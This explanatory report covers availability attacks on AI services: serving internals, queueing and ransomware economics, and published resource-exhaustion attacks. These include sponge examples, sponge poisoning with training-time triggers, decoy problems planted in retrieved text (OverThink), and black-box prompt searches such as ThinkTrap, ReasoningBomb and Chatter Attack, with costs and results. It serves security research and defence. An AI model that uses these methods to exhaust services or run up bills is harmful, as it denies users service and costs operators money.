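# Attacks on the availability of AI systems: slowdown, shutdown and ransomware

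## What it means for an AI system to be available

An availability attack makes an AI system slow, useless or unreachable. It succeeds once the people who rely on the system cannot use it in time, even if the attacker has not stolen the model or changed its answers. An attacker might send a chatbot a question that keeps it generating text for many minutes, or flood the service with traffic. An attacker might also break into the operator's network, encrypt the stored model and demand a ransom.

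### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists judge computer systems by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access secrets. An AI company's most valuable secret is often its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A thief who copies them breaches confidentiality even if the service keeps running normally. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without permission. An attacker breaches integrity by adding doctored examples to training data so that a coding assistant suggests insecure code. Availability means that the system answers its legitimate users correctly enough and soon enough to be useful. If a hospital's image-reading software takes a day to process an urgent scan, the hospital has lost availability, even though no secret has leaked and the answer may be right.

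The standard definition of availability includes timing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an availability attack on generative AI as interference with other users' "timely and consistent access" to its outputs or functions. It uses "privacy" where most security writers use "confidentiality", and adds a fourth goal, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions.

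A single attack can violate more than one security property. Poisoning training data is tampering, but when it spoils a model's answers to all kinds of input, it also makes the system unusable. The NIST taxonomy lists such poisoning among availability attacks.

Availability can fail in at least six ways:

| Form of loss | What happens |
|---|---|
| Delay | The answer arrives too late to help |
| Error | The user gets a failure message or a broken answer |
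| Refusal | The model declines a legitimate request |
| Exhausted budget | The operator hits a spending or usage limit |
| Outage | Nothing responds |
| Destroyed files | The machines work, but the model or its data is gone |

These forms of unavailability can overlap. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes cases at Microsoft in which the front end cut off long requests with a timeout error, although the machines behind it eventually finished the work. The delay became an error, and the computing used for the answer was wasted.

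Refusal is the least obvious way for a system to be unavailable. The digital-rights group Access Now, in *Artificial Insecurity*, cites Google's Bard chatbot, which allegedly gave a stock reply to any question mentioning Gaza. A refusal counts as lost availability only when the service exists to answer that kind of request; a chatbot that declines to help with a crime is working as intended. Access Now also reports a case with no attacker, in which a professor in Germany changed a data setting in ChatGPT and permanently lost two years of chats and project folders.

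An attacker can also aim to exhaust the victim's budget. A "denial of wallet" attack runs up the victim's usage bill, whether or not it slows the service.

### The path of a request

A request to a large hosted model passes through several layers before reaching the model. In the Microsoft service that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, a gateway receives the request from the internet. A load balancer then picks a group of machines to handle it, based on regular health checks and each group's free processor capacity. The balancer can also cap the number of tokens waiting for service. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.

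The request then goes to the serving software, also called the inference engine, which sits between the web interface and the low-level code that runs on the graphics processors (GPUs). It admits and schedules requests and manages memory. If the GPUs are full, the request waits in a queue.

Once the serving software admits the request, the model reads the whole prompt in a phase called prefill. It processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the processor's raw computing speed limits how fast prefill runs. Longer prompts take more computation. According to *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025), the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 32,000-token prompt takes four times as much as a 16,000-token one. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026),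 whose test prompts averaged at most 4,096 tokens, treats the work of reading a prompt in one pass as proportional to its length. The two are compatible because the squared part comes from relating every token to all the earlier ones, which matters little until prompts grow long.

Then the model generates its answer, in a phase called decode. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next, until it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. These steps cannot run in parallel, because each depends on the one before. The number of steps is also unknown in advance.

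The server keeps a key-value cache in the processor's memory so that it doesn't have to recompute everything at each step. The cache stores intermediate results for every request in progress: two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each token at each layer of the model. Every new token adds to the cache, and to generate it the server must read everything the cache holds for that request. Memory speed limits this phase, and the processor's arithmetic units are partly idle.

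In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated that each token took 800 kilobytes of cache in OPT, an older model with 13 billion weights. One request at the model's limit of 2,048 tokens could therefore fill 1.6 gigabytes. On a 40-gigabyte GPU, the weights of a model that size took about 65% of the memory and left close to 30% for the cache, or some 12 gigabytes, which is enough for seven full-length requests. Agrawal and colleagues note that newer designs use a technique called grouped-query attention, which cuts the cache by a factor of four to eight. But prompts have also grown. In a trace of real traffic from the Kimi chatbot that they cite, the median prompt was 6,345 tokens long and one in a hundred exceeded 61,000.

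Memory matters so much because servers handle many requests at once. Each pass through the model requires loading the weights from memory, which takes as long for one request as for fifty, so operators group requests into batches. Early systems made the whole batch start and finish together, so short requests had to wait for long ones. Modern servers use continuous batching, which replaces finished requests with waiting ones after every pass. A new request may wait for a single pass instead of a whole batch if the cache has room. If the cache fills up, the scheduler has to hold back new requests, or evict some running ones and resume them later.

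With continuous batching, requests from different users share a machine. Ramani and Tantawi model the time for each pass as a fixed overhead plus some work for each active request, with more for longer texts. Their predictions of the gap between tokens came within about 5% of measurements for one language model and 8% for another. However, they took those measurements at light to moderate load, and their model assumes that requests arrive independently. They note that real traffic comes in bursts, which makes their predictions of waiting time too low. This error grows as a server nears saturation, and an attacker would try to create both the bursts and the saturation.

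Two measurements describe what the user experiences. Time to first token is how long a user waits for an answer to begin, including the time spent queuing, processing the prompt and generating the first token. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on simulating such servers, defines time per output token as the average time for each token after the first. Half the requests to the Microsoft service in June 2025 got their first token within a tenth of a second. Agrawal and colleagues equate ordinary reading speed with about six tokens per second, so a chatbot slower than that keeps its reader waiting.

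Both numbers can be misleading. If a server takes 20 milliseconds for each of 99 tokens and then stalls for two seconds before the hundredth, the average is only about 40 milliseconds per token, but the stall would ruin a spoken conversation. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which they produce while working on a problem, before the final answer. If a model generates 3,000 of these at 50 per second without showing them, the server may record a fast first token while the user looks at an empty screen for a minute.

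### Where an attacker can aim

The model is the most exposed part, because anyone with an account can send it text. An attacker can look for a sponge example, an input built to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks on energy and response time need only black-box access, which means the attacker can send requests and read replies but can't see inside the model, including its weights.

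Attackers can also target the serving software. Gateways, schedulers and cache managers have bugs like any other program, and an attacker who finds one may be able to crash the server or fill its memory without knowing anything about the model. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on hosting platforms to the general cybersecurity literature. This division is sensible, but someone who reads only the machine-learning literature will learn a lot about inputs that exhaust a model's resources and little about stolen passwords or failed disks.

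An agent's availability also depends on its tools. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools such as search, code or other programs, and each result is added to the text the model reads next. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool can therefore influence the agent without an account on the service. A tool that never returns a result can stall the whole task, and one that keeps prompting further calls can multiply the task's cost.

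A running AI service depends on files called model artefacts: weights, training checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model in training), datasets and search indexes. If an attacker encrypts or deletes them, a server that has already loaded its weights may keep running, at least until its next restart. The lasting damage depends on whether the operator has copies elsewhere. The operator can download a public model again, but a checkpoint from an unfinished training run may exist in only one place.

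Finally, an AI system's availability depends on the data centre, including its power and network. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that the substations and large transformers serving AI data centres are usually only lightly protected, that a successful strike on one could take a site offline for months, and that most sites have only short-term backup power. Backup power does not help if someone cuts the fibre-optic cables.

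Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Six months later, the company told customers that it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). These were general cloud sites, so the loss affected AI systems and everything else customers ran there.

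A denial-of-service attack stops legitimate users from using a service, classically by flooding a server with traffic. The attack is "distributed" if the traffic comes from many machines at once, which makes it harder to block.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. In double extortion, the criminals also threaten to publish a stolen copy of the files, so a victim with good backups still has a reason to pay.

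### What counts as critical AI infrastructure

"Critical AI infrastructure" covers both the computing that serves AI and the AI that hospitals, utilities or governments rely on. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes dependence in both directions. Operators increasingly use AI to manage power grids, transport and communications, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecoms. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, Dave Wulf, a former US homeland security official, says that an attack on a water system or a substation could take down a data centre's AI, and with it a service that other critical sectors use.

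How much they rely on it is harder to establish. ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week. Frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, since an official who loses a drafting tool can write the letter by hand. Pendleton and colleagues distinguish uses by the consequences of failure: a failed model at a bank may mean an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to take over if it fails.

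US law defines "critical infrastructure" more narrowly. Under a 2001 act, the term covers only systems and assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This is a test of availability, since theft alone would not meet it. The government recognises 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, and as of August 2026 AI was not one of them. ARI wants the president to add it. Designation would give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

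### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can show what resources an attack should require and how much it should harm the victim. Laboratory experiments test whether and how well the attack works against a single model, a shared server, an agent, or a system that refuses requests or answers too late, but they cannot show whether anyone carries it out outside the laboratory. Incident records from deployed services show what has taken AI systems offline in practice, though operators choose what to publish.

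Statistics and hospital studies measure the effects of ransomware on organisations and patients, which come mostly from the loss of non-AI systems. Case reports show that criminals have targeted AI systems specifically, but not how often. Experts have assessed how the loss of availability compares with theft and tampering, but there are few direct measurements. The different kinds of evidence conflict, since experimenters report large slowdowns while records of real outages mostly show ordinary faults.

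## Theory: why delay and extortion can be cheap for the attacker

An attack on availability is cheap when the attacker spends much less than the victim loses. A few short formulas show when this happens with long answers, crowded servers and ransom demands, but not whether attackers meet those conditions in practice. That depends on factors such as the operator's spare capacity, its per-account limits and the age of its backups.

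### What a request costs

To a first approximation, every token costs the provider the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, write the cost of a request as:

cost ≈ cost per token × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

The cost per token covers computing, memory and energy. The user writes the input, but the model's behaviour determines the length of its reasoning and answer, so a short question can be expensive to answer. If a 100-token question leads to 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 400-token answer, the question accounts for less than 3% of the cost.

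This formula understates the work needed to generate long outputs. The model's attention mechanism relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so the server rereads the request's whole key-value cache for every new token. The cache grows as the answer does, so each token requires more reading than the last. Since 1 + 2 + ... + m = m(m + 1)/2, this part of the work grows roughly with the square of the length for long outputs.

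Ramani and Tantawi estimated these times for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Processing a token took about 0.02 milliseconds, and reading a cached token took about 0.000055 milliseconds. At those rates, a 100-token prompt with a 400-token answer needs about 17 milliseconds of work. The same prompt with a 4,000-token answer needs about 546 milliseconds, or 33 times as much. The simple formula predicts 8 times as much.

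Those figures leave out a fixed overhead of 6.7 milliseconds for each pass through the model, which all the requests in a batch share. If 50 requests share it, the long answer takes about 15 times as much processing time as the short one, which is still nearly double the simple prediction.

### Who pays for the tokens

The amplification ratio is the number of tokens a request makes the model generate, divided by the number of tokens in the request. Liu and colleagues, whose attack averaged a ratio of about 287, argue that an attacker does best with the shortest prompt that reliably produces a very long output. If an operator caps outputs at 32,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt that reaches the cap has a ratio of 320, compared with 32 for a 1,000-token prompt that reaches it.

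However, the provider generates 32,000 tokens in both cases and does slightly more work for the longer prompt. A high ratio helps the attacker mainly when they have to pay for or ration input. If the operator limits the number of messages instead, the work each message causes matters more than the ratio.

With many chatbot subscriptions, the user pays a flat fee for a quota of messages, and the provider bears the cost of long answers. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request that generates 20,000 tokens costs about 3 cents. Someone who sent 100 of these a day for a month would use about $90 worth of tokens, perhaps on a $20 plan. The provider's real loss would be smaller, since token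 prices normally include a margin.

If the provider charges per token, the attacker pays for the long answers. A million of the same requests would cost the attacker about $30,000, which would go to the provider. Wang and colleagues point out that such an attack is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds the bill.

Per-token pricing doesn't protect everyone, though. If a shop offers its customers a free chatbot and buys the tokens from a model provider, an attacker can run up the shop's bill by making the chatbot produce long answers. This is called a denial-of-wallet attack. Excessive generation can also make the service slower and less stable for other users, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*.

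### The attackers' share of the computing

Suppose that a fraction f of all requests come from attackers, and that each costs k times as much as an ordinary request. The attackers' requests then use fk units of computing for every 1 − f units that ordinary requests use, so:

attackers' share = fk / (fk + 1 − f)

If attackers send 10% of requests and each needs ten times the usual computing, they use 1 unit for every 0.9 that everyone else uses, or 53% of the total. The total is also 1.9 times what it would be if every request were ordinary. If attackers sent only 1% of requests, each would have to need 99 times the usual computing for them to use half the total.

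Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which 10% of the traffic was malicious and responses could be up to about 32,000 tokens long. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time. By the formula, each one must have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary request. But they also report that the attack produced only six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries, which would give a share of 40% to 44% if computing time were proportional to tokens. The extra computation that attention requires in long outputs may explain part of the gap, as may a different mix of ordinary requests.

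The result depends heavily on f and k, which the operator can partly control by limiting accounts and messages to reduce f and capping output length to reduce k.

### Why a busy server slows so sharply

An attacker can delay requests to a busy server without using most of its computing capacity. A server's utilisation is the fraction of time it is working, which equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the average time needed to serve one. If requests arrive every ten seconds on average and each takes eight seconds, utilisation is 80%.

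The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles requests one at a time, in order. A new request must wait for the requests ahead of it and then be served itself. If there are N requests in the system on average, this takes N + 1 service times. N also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends in the system, a rule known as Little's law. Combining the two gives:

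average time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI servers. A request spends 2 service times in the system at 50% utilisation, 5 at 80% and 20 at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more work but makes each request take four times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

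An attacker can add a lot of work to a server without sending many requests. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) models service time as depending on the number of reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning can overload a server even if the number of requests stays the same. Suppose a server is busy 80% of the time. If an attacker adds one request for every hundred ordinary ones, and each takes 18.75 times as long to process as an ordinary request, the server will be busy 95% of the time.

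In a strict first-come, first-served queue, these long requests also delay every request behind them. Singh and colleagues give a standard correction for varying service times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which multiplies the waiting time by (1 + C²)/2, where C is the standard deviation of service times divided by their average. If every ordinary request takes exactly one unit of time, the average wait at 80% utilisation is 2 units, and the attacker's long requests raise it to about 36.

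The formula for the simplest queue rests on several assumptions. Requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The server handles one request at a time, and any number can wait. Real AI servers break all of these:

- **Arrivals come in bursts, which lengthen waits.** Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day trace of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which the burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next.
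- **Servers handle many requests together.** Each pass slows as the batch grows, but continuous batching lets short requests finish ahead of long ones while memory lasts, which removes much of the harm from uneven lengths.
- **Requests take up more memory as they run.** *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) notes that standard queueing models have nothing like the ever-growing key-value cache. Wang and colleagues calculate that recomputing the cache of an evicted request takes time that grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so an overloaded server can create more work for itself.
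- **Operators respond to overload.** They can turn requests away or add machines. Singh and colleagues say that, near saturation, admitting 5% fewer requests can cut the delay that the slowest 1% of requests exceed by 30% or more. Ramani and Tantawi built a controller that added copies of a model as traffic rose fourfold, and it missed a delay target in only 7 of 127 checks. But adding machines costs money, so the attack may still hurt the operator.

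Singh and colleagues argue that delay also rises steeply near full load in more realistic queueing models. The figures of 5 and 20 service times are therefore best read as an illustration of that rise, not a forecast for any particular service.

### When paying a ransom looks cheaper

A ransomware attacker can also impose a large loss at a low cost, then demand payment to end it. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) present the first game-theoretic model of ransomware in *On the Economics of Ransomware*. In their model, the attacker's profit is the ransoms collected minus the effort of attacking and the fixed cost of developing the software. The attacker pays that fixed cost once, however many victims pay.

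For a victim who considers only its own immediate costs, paying looks cheaper when:

ransom < chance that decryption works × (daily loss × days saved + cost of redoing work since the last backup)

The bracket contains the losses a working key would avoid. If the key fails, the victim suffers those losses and also loses the ransom.

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) found that 2.5% of the paying victims it studied never received a key, and another 6.7% received one that was partial, late or unusable at first. Counting all of these as failures puts the chance that decryption works at about 91%. This estimate may be too high for victims in general, since those who doubted the attacker were probably less likely to pay.

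Consider a company that loses $100,000 for each day it is offline. Paying would bring it back three days sooner, and each day of work since the last backup would cost $50,000 to redo. If decryption has a 90% chance of working, the age of the backup makes a large difference:

| | 30-day-old backup | Day-old backup |
|---|---|---|
| Three more days offline | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Redoing lost work | $1,500,000 | $50,000 |
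| Total avoidable loss | $1,800,000 | $350,000 |
| Highest ransom that looks worth paying | $1,620,000 | $315,000 |

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of organisations hit by ransomware, reports a median demand of $698,000. The company in this example would save money by paying this amount if its backup were a month old, but not if it were a day old. An AI developer might have to redo all the training since its last surviving checkpoint.

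Laszka and colleagues reach a simpler rule, in which a victim pays if the ransom is no more than the cost of permanent data loss divided by how often it makes backups. They assume that payment always restores the data and does not shorten the interruption. In their model, if the ransom is low enough, a company does best to plan its backups only for ordinary failures, because it would pay an attacker anyway. But if many organisations back up more often, attackers can't charge as much, and some attacks stop being profitable. In the records that Meurs and colleagues studied, victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay, which fits the model's basic logic.

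An attacker wants to demand just under the most that the victim will pay, but has to guess that amount. The victim's revenue is one clue. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue below $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter to victims, including the threat to publish stolen data in double extortion. Victims may also distrust the attacker far more than the success rate above justifies. In *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australian victims, mostly about attacks unrelated to the victims' work, and found that the vast majority refused to pay because they distrusted the offenders. The Australian government advises victims never to pay, partly because paying can make them more likely to be attacked again.

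Payment also funds and encourages attacks on others, a harm that the victim has little reason to consider. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models this as a multi-period game in which each firm's decision to pay raises the risk for all firms. A tax or subsidy could discourage payment without a ban if attackers do not adapt. But if attackers adjust their demands in response, such measures may even make victims more willing to pay, and a ban may be the only policy that works.

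## Experiments on single models: making one answer take longer

The harm a malicious request can do depends on how much more computing it uses than an ordinary one, which is k in the formula for the attackers' share. Researchers have spent several years trying to increase k. In their basic experiment, they send requests to a single model one at a time and record the energy, time or tokens each request uses. This doesn't measure whether other users have to wait, and a server with spare capacity may absorb the extra work even when an answer takes 30 times as long as usual.

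### Sponge examples and sponge poisoning

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2020. Some of these inputs make a model run less efficiently on its hardware. In many neural networks, an artificial neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can search for an input that makes more neurons produce non-zero outputs, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications. The network then needs more computation, even though its answer can stay the same. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes this as reducing the network's sparsity, meaning its share of zeros.

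Other sponge examples exploit how text is broken into tokens. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* quotes the sponge paper's observation that inputs of the same size can require "very different amounts of time and energy". A line of rare characters may break into several dozen tokens and take much longer to process than a line of common words, which may break into a dozen.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a later paper on similar attacks, reports that sponge examples raised energy use and response time roughly 30-fold on language models whose internals Shumailov and colleagues could see. They also tested a commercial translation service without access to its internals, and a single input raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. That increase of several thousand times is so large partly because the normal response time was so short.

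Finding these inputs takes a lot of computing. One method, a genetic algorithm, starts with random inputs, keeps those that take the model the most time or energy, and varies them, so it works with black-box access. Another method follows gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result, so it requires white-box access. For image models, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) describes simpler inputs that had a similar effect and took a fraction of the computing to find.

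An attacker with access to training can make the model itself slow. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) altered the training process so that the finished model used more energy and time on every input, without anyone having to craft special inputs. The attacker needs to control only a few of the model's updates, as could happen when a company outsources training or when many devices contribute to it. In these tests, sponge poisoning almost cancelled the benefit of the specialised hardware, and the researchers concluded that cleaning a poisoned model may be too expensive for most users.

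*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) notes that poisoning barely reduces the model's accuracy. A buyer who checks only the answers would therefore miss it. Zhang and colleagues list related attacks on reasoning models, including BadThink and BadReasoner, in which a hidden trigger planted during training causes needlessly long reasoning.

Attacks on zero-skipping can at most cancel the savings from that shortcut. An attacker can slow a chatbot down more because the length of its answer can vary so much.

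### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Most attacks on chatbots try to lengthen the answer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between overthinking and unbounded drift. A model that overthinks stays on its task and can still stop normally, but it adds needless checks and detail, such as verifying a simple sum ten times. In unbounded drift, the task no longer reliably controls what the model writes, and the model may loop, for example by printing the same paragraph until it reaches a length limit. An answer's length is not enough to tell the two apart, and overthinking can turn into drift.

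Some attacks lengthen an answer by making the model less likely to end it. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the marker that ends the answer. If this end marker always had a 1% chance, answers would average 100 tokens. At 0.01% they would average 10,000, unless a limit cut them off. Engorgio, an attack that Dong, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, searches for prompts that keep the end marker's probability low. The search uses gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model's weights.

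LoopLLM steers the model into repetition. Its search relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Once a model starts to repeat itself, each repetition makes another more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite research that traced this tendency to some neurons in the middle layers that detect a repeated pattern and others in later layers that strengthen the copying.

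In the OverThink attack, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in text that a model retrieves. When an application fetches the text to answer a user's ordinary question, the model also spends reasoning tokens on the decoy. The user may notice only a delay or a larger bill.

Later researchers retested two of these attacks while presenting their own. Liu and colleagues found that ten models' answers to Engorgio's prompts averaged only 282 to 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt, compared with 1,158 for short factual questions. But Engorgio is designed for models whose internals the attacker can see, and this test treated them as black boxes. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran Engorgio on three open models, whose answers to grade-school maths problems were 1.3 to 3.4 times the usual length.

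OverThink's results varied far more. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one version drew an average of 100 tokens from DeepSeek-V3, 11,301 from GPT-5 and 31,498 from MiniMax-M2. They criticise the attack's low amplification ratio of about 6, which results from its long planted text. The low ratio matters little to an attacker who puts the text on a web page, because the application's operator pays for the model to read it. Miao and colleagues tried four versions on their three models and got answers 0.8 to 3.4 times the usual length.

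Researchers have less evidence about drift in commercial models. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the research, especially on drift, uses white-box methods, which require access to a model's internals, and companies rarely give outsiders that access.

### ThinkTrap: searching by trial and error

An attacker with only black-box access can try many prompts and keep those that draw long replies, but the number of possible prompts makes this difficult. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, calculates that the internal representation of a 100-token prompt for a large Llama model contains more than 400,000 numbers. Its method instead searches among much shorter lists of numbers. A fixed formula turns each list into a prompt, and the program sends the prompt to the service and counts the tokens in the reply. The search moves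 towards lists that drew longer replies.

In June and July 2025, they tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral's Magistral and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-o4. They used 20-token prompts and capped replies at 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, a search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt whose reply reached the cap. On the other four, the search took up to 100,000 tokens and less than an hour. At the prices of the time, a successful search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents on Gemini and 44 cents on the OpenAI model.

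Ten thousand tokens are enough for only two replies of the maximum length, or about a dozen replies of about 800 tokens, the length DeepSeek-R1 used for short factual questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. If the search succeeded after so few attempts, prompts that reach the cap must be fairly common.

ThinkTrap's cap on reply length also makes its result hard to interpret, because an ordinary question can use more tokens than the cap allows. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A student who pasted in one of those problems could have cost the provider four times as much as the longest reply allowed in ThinkTrap's tests.

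ThinkTrap's prompts did not transfer well. Li and colleagues sent other models the prompts they had found for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Other Llama models and most unrelated models replied with fewer than 800 tokens. The prompts worked better on models with the same DeepSeek training, which suggests that the weakness came from that training and not from the Llama design. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the search for most targets, but the search is cheap enough that this is a minor obstacle.

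### ReasoningBomb: training a model to write costly puzzles

A search that tests prompts by measuring the model's replies slows down as the prompts improve, because stronger prompts take longer to answer. Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength on a server with eight GPUs. The weakest took 23 seconds, the strongest took 191 seconds, and all seven together took about ten minutes. ReasoningBomb avoids this wait by predicting the length of the reasoning, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt.

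The attacker runs the prompt once through an open model with 32 billion weights on their own machines, without generating an answer. The predictor, a small neural network, then estimates from the model's internal state how long the reasoning would be. On prompts outside its training data, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.56, and the predictor picked the longer-running of two prompts 71% of the time. It did about as well on a different model. However, these figures exclude answers that reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, the ones an attacker most wants to find.

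A rough ranking was good enough to train another model, with 8 billion weights, to write puzzles. The researchers first showed it 100 examples for each of three length limits: 128, 256 and 512 tokens. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher score. A puzzle scored well if the predictor estimated that it would lead to long reasoning and it differed from the others in its batch. Without the reward for variety, the model wrote almost the same puzzle every time. A puzzle that exceeded the length limit scored nothing. A penalty for straying from the original model's style kept the puzzles readable, so filters for strange text would not catch them.

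Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on ten models, two of which do not produce separate reasoning. The table shows the average number of tokens each model generated on the puzzles with a 256-token limit.

| Model | Short factual questions | AIME problems | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no separate reasoning) | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| Kimi-K2 (no separate reasoning) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
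| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 22,597 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| **Average** | **1,158** | **11,926** | **18,759** |

The eight reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens on these puzzles. The amplification ratio of 286.7 comes from a different setting with a 128-token limit, where prompts averaged 60 tokens and produced about 17,100. With the 256-token limit, the ratio was 104.

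The apparent size of the effect depends on the comparison. The puzzles led to 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions did. Liu and colleagues' figure of six to seven times comes from comparing the puzzles with a mix that also includes harder everyday questions. Their server simulation used only the short factual questions as ordinary traffic, which probably explains why each malicious request took about 16 times as much computing as an ordinary one.

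The puzzles led to only 1.6 times as many tokens as AIME problems did, and Kimi-K2 wrote less for the puzzles than for the AIME problems. Much of the effect came without any special training. When the researchers asked the original 8-billion-weight model for difficult puzzles, those puzzles led to responses averaging 13,904 tokens. Training increased this average by 35%.

The figures for the commercial models come from small samples. To avoid burdening the services, the researchers sent them only a tenth of each large set of prompts, which left 15 ReasoningBomb puzzles and three AIME problems. Still, the puzzles worked on commercial models that were not used in the training, whereas ThinkTrap's prompts mostly failed on unrelated models.

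### Chatter Attack: making the model doubt itself

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao and colleagues try to control only the first few words of the answer. They argue that attacks like Engorgio, which try to control an entire long answer, are unreliable because a single unexpected token can return the model to its normal course. Chatter Attack puts a short string of tokens before an ordinary question. The researchers choose the string so that the model is likely to begin with a phrase that expresses doubt or a change of plan, keeps referring back to that phrase in its later reasoning, and remains uncertain about each next token.

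The string is gibberish. In one example, the model was asked how much a babysitter earned in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. It treated the gibberish as a mysterious code and generated 16,384 tokens, the maximum, trying to work out what it meant. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this looks more like drift than overthinking, although the text doesn't repeat word for word.

With white-box access, the attack lengthened a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model's average answer on grade-school maths problems from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times the original length. On the same problems, answers grew only 7.8-fold on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 3.3-fold on QwQ-32b, the other two models in the main test. Many of the longest answers hit the length limit before reaching a result, so the attack also reduced accuracy. On a harder set of maths problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%.

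The researchers then sent strings that they had found on small models to commercial services. On grade-school maths, answers from OpenAI's o3 grew 2.2-fold and those from the full DeepSeek-R1 only 1.2-fold. A black-box version of the attack did better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights:

| Task | Usual tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9-fold |
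| Expert academic questions | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2-fold |
| Professional work tasks | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0-fold |
| Computing tasks in a terminal | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6-fold |

Token use grew by the largest multiple on the easiest task, but a grade-school problem under attack still used fewer tokens than an ordinary terminal task. An attacker who wants to waste computing power would do better to start with a hard task.

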